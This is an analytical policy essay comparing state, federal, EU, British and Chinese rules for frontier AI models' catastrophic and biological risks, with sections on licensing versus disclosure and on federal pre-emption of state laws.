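California first tried a stricter approach with Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, build in a way to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon. If a violation led to deaths or serious damage, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

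Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He had a point about biology, since the bill's threshold would have missed genome models such as Evo 2. But that is a reason to cover more models, and the veto kept the bill's rules from applying to any.

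A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but drops the ban on releasing risky models. Since January 2026, developers of models above that threshold have had to publish a report on each new one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about the results. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

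California law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but a developer that follows a weak framework may still be complying. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. When Anthropic reworded its higher biological threshold in 2026, for example, the state had no power under this law to make it keep the old wording.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature originally passed a version that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and can fine them up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

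Illinois added a requirement for independent audits through SB 315, which became law in July 2026. Such audits make it harder for a company to publish a framework and then neglect it.

### Europe, Britain and China

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also add models trained with fewer operations, based on their capabilities.

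Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For CBRN, they must consider whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or significantly increases the harm they could do. This test covers both amateurs who need a chatbot's help and experts who want to make something more harmful than what occurs in nature.

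The company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model, and sends a report to the Commission's AI Office. It usually has to let independent evaluators test the model too, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. The company chooses the criteria for acceptable risk, but it must not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable by those criteria. This is stricter than California's law.

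OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $5 billion could be fined up to $150 million, which is 150 times California's maximum for one violation.

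The European rules may already influence American companies. The Congressional Research Service describes a governance framework that OpenAI published in May 2026, which covers the same four risks as the EU code.

Britain has no equivalent law. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but more than two years later it had not introduced a bill. It relies on voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute.

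China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments for many public chatbots, but they mostly concern the content chatbots may produce, and they apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A national framework from September 2025 lists the spread of knowledge about biological weapons among AI's risks, but it is only guidance. Neither would do much about a Chinese model that someone downloads abroad, such as GLM-5.2.

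### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules than any state has adopted. In April 2024 four senators, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King, published a plan for federal oversight of the most advanced models. The plan dealt only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office. Under its tiered licences, a developer might release a low-risk model openly but offer a riskier one only to vetted customers.

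In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which was based on the plan. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office would design a test, the developer would run it and submit the results, and the office could then take up to 90 days to review them. If the office found the safeguards insufficient, it could forbid the release. Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model could go to prison for up to ten years.

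The senators dropped the word "licence" from the bill, but it gave the office power to forbid releases, which comes close to licensing. It also authorised $50 million for the office, five times what CAISI is allocated now. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, two weeks after the senators introduced it.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The Energy Department would run classified tests, and developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model parameters on request. A company that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill would not block the release of a model that did badly in the tests, as long as its developer cooperated. The department would use the results to recommend permanent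 rules, possibly including licences, within 360 days.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill does not mention biological weapons. It refers to "weaponization" by foreign adversaries, terrorist organisations and other adversaries of the US government, so it is unclear whether its tests would consider a lone attacker with no political cause. In June 2026, the bill tracker Legisletter showed no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to committee on the day it was introduced.

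The House bill closest to the state laws is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It would require everyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on it. Companies that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years, and earned more than $50 million, would have to publish a risk framework and pay for an annual audit. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

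According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The first order could last 45 days. A final order could last 90 days and be renewed if the Secretary found that the danger remained. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order.

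| Law or bill | Developers covered | Biological harm | Testing and disclosure | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Expert-level help with a weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage | Published framework, model reports and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
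| EU AI Act and code (in force) | General-purpose models over 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the Commission | Significantly lower barriers to an attack, or greater harm from one | Tests, usually with outside evaluators, and a report to the AI Office | Up to 3% of revenue or €15 million, and possible withdrawal |
| Romney and colleagues' bill (lapsed) | Over 10²⁶ operations | More risk than a person without a covered model would pose | Government-designed test, then a review of up to 90 days | Up to $1 million a day, and prison for releasing a forbidden model |
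| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (in committee) | Over 10²⁶ operations | "Weaponization", with no mention of biology | Classified testing by the Energy Department | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (in committee) | Over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Help that isn't publicly available, with the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53 | Framework, audits and, for the largest, independent verification | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

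Two other Senate bills have narrower aims, and neither would let the government stop the release of an AI model. The Congressional Research Service reports that S. 3952 would have NIST write standards and build evaluation tools for AI, and includes provisions against the unintended use of AI to develop chemical, biological and radiological threats. S. 4363 would have the next national biodefence assessment consider the risks of engineering biology and how to modernise the relevant laws.

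None of these bills had become law by December 2026. Those still before Congress, including the Gottheimer and Lawler bill on testing by the National Security Agency, will lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress opens on 3 January.

### When does help count as dangerous?

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find "in a substantially similar form" somewhere other than a foundation model. The exclusion is meant to stop regulators from counting it as a risk when a chatbot repeats a textbook. This is a weakness, especially for biology, because a chatbot might help a beginner a great deal by explaining and applying public material. Lawyers could argue that such tailored help is not "substantially similar" to scientific papers, but the text leaves the question open.

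Romney and colleagues avoided this problem. The office they proposed would first have estimated how well a person could create a threat without a covered model, then how much the model added. This added ability, called uplift, is harder to measure than whether a fact is on the internet, but it is what governments fear.

The casualty thresholds also exclude smaller attacks. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people, fewer than the 50 deaths or serious injuries specified in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. This limit seems reasonable for rules about catastrophes, though a government might still want to know if a model helped with a smaller attack.

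These rules mostly do not cover biological design tools. Romney and colleagues explicitly included models built for biology, but only those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and no known biological model came near that when they wrote. The FRONTIER Act covers only general-purpose models. It would also let officials raise its computing threshold, but not lower it as training methods improve.

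### Approval before release, or disclosure?

The best argument for licensing is that penalties come too late, because a fine can't undo a pandemic and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Licensing also holds careless companies to the same standard as careful ones, and the officials who issue licences can consider secret intelligence about attackers. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, called for assessment before release, audits and licences for the most advanced systems. ControlAI, another campaign group, wants licences to cover development as well as release.

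An official who must approve or refuse a model needs a test that can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and neither written tests nor trials with people can do that reliably yet. An agency that expected blame for any disaster would probably delay models whose risks it couldn't measure. The delay would hold back vaccine researchers along with other users, and it would not apply to Chinese developers.

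Supporters of disclosure can reply that companies know their models best, and that publishing their methods lets outsiders compare them and spot weak ones. Disclosure also gives legislators evidence for stricter rules later, while placing little burden on research now. But public disclosure is least useful in biology, because the most important details are too dangerous to publish. The FRONTIER Act allows companies to redact their reports to protect public safety, so readers might learn that a model passed its virology tests but not what the tests were. A verifier with access to the unredacted records could judge the tests properly.

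The FRONTIER Act is a compromise between the two approaches. Officials would have to recognise an emergency, but would not have to approve every model. For example, if a verifier found that a model could guide beginners through making a dangerous virus even with its filters on, the verifier would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model while experts investigated.

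This seems better suited to the current evidence than a full licensing system, but only the very largest developers would need a verifier. A smaller company could therefore release an open-weight model before anyone independent had examined its biological abilities. Requiring an outside biological test before the release of any open-weight model above the threshold would solve most of this problem.

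The act also sets a loose standard for safeguards, accepting a developer's measures if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a hypothetical model that saved 1,000 lives a year through faster medical research and caused an average of 100 deaths a year through misuse would meet the standard, even if a better filter could prevent 90 of those deaths with almost no harm to research. A stricter law would require the developer to take every reasonable precaution.

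Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, called in November for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

### What the companies ask for

Anthropic published a proposal for governments in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, developers of frontier models would test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. The risks are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. The proposal's second part covers how society can prepare for threats that AI may speed up, particularly biological and cyber ones.

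OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September. This was a change from March 2025, when it asked the White House to protect companies from state AI laws if they worked with the federal government voluntarily.

The two companies already test their models for biological risks and publish frameworks, so rules like these would cost them less than they would cost a competitor that does neither. This gives them a commercial reason to support regulation, but their existing work also shows that a company can meet the duties they are asking for. Legislators should be more sceptical of the details, such as who chooses the auditor and whether a national law would override stricter state laws.

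### Should a national law override the states?

The technology industry has sought federal pre-emption of state AI laws, meaning a federal law that would override them, with little success so far. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.

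Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president can't eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes his campaign against each attempt to do so. He is right that an executive order alone can't cancel a state statute, but the White House can still pressure state legislators.

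Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, that resembled California's law. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A state House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed in the senate.

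In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would impose federal duties on frontier developers and limit state legislation for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said the draft would turn the existing floor of state laws "into a federal ceiling". Fiefia has said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the limit.

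The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, had a narrower clause. It would have barred states from placing new duties on developers concerning independent audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets, so the clause would have affected most of the American rules described here. States would have kept their laws on how people use AI and on protecting children.

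Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues for a single standard. A company offers the same model in all 50 states, and he says conflicting definitions and duties create confusion and fall hardest on small businesses. The concern about small businesses has little force against the frontier laws, which reserve their heaviest duties for companies with huge revenues. CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA, on its own assumptions, expects from faster adoption of AI. Because the estimate covers state AI laws in general, it provides very little information about the cost of publishing a biosecurity framework.

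The argument for national rules is stronger for biological weapons in particular, because infections cross state borders and the federal government has intelligence, secure laboratories and cleared staff that states lack. Fiefia himself thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, so he and the companies disagree less about biological risks than about AI regulation as a whole.

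The main objection to pre-emption is that Congress has not passed a strong law to replace the state laws. A weak national law that blocked stricter ones could leave the public less protected than it is now. States can also experiment, as Illinois did with audits, and Congress can copy what works.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one, while the federal law would override weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues, and Trahan may go ahead without him when Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

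A national minimum is better for safety, but it wouldn't give companies the single set of rules they want. Someone, perhaps a court, would also have to decide which law was more protective if, for example, a state demanded incident reports within 24 hours but accepted less detail than the federal government did.

In a debate on 1 December, Fiefia and Butler said they did not expect a comprehensive federal AI law within a year, while Schruers expected some action but doubted it would be comprehensive (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia, who has won a seat in Utah's senate, plans to reintroduce his bill there in the coming session.
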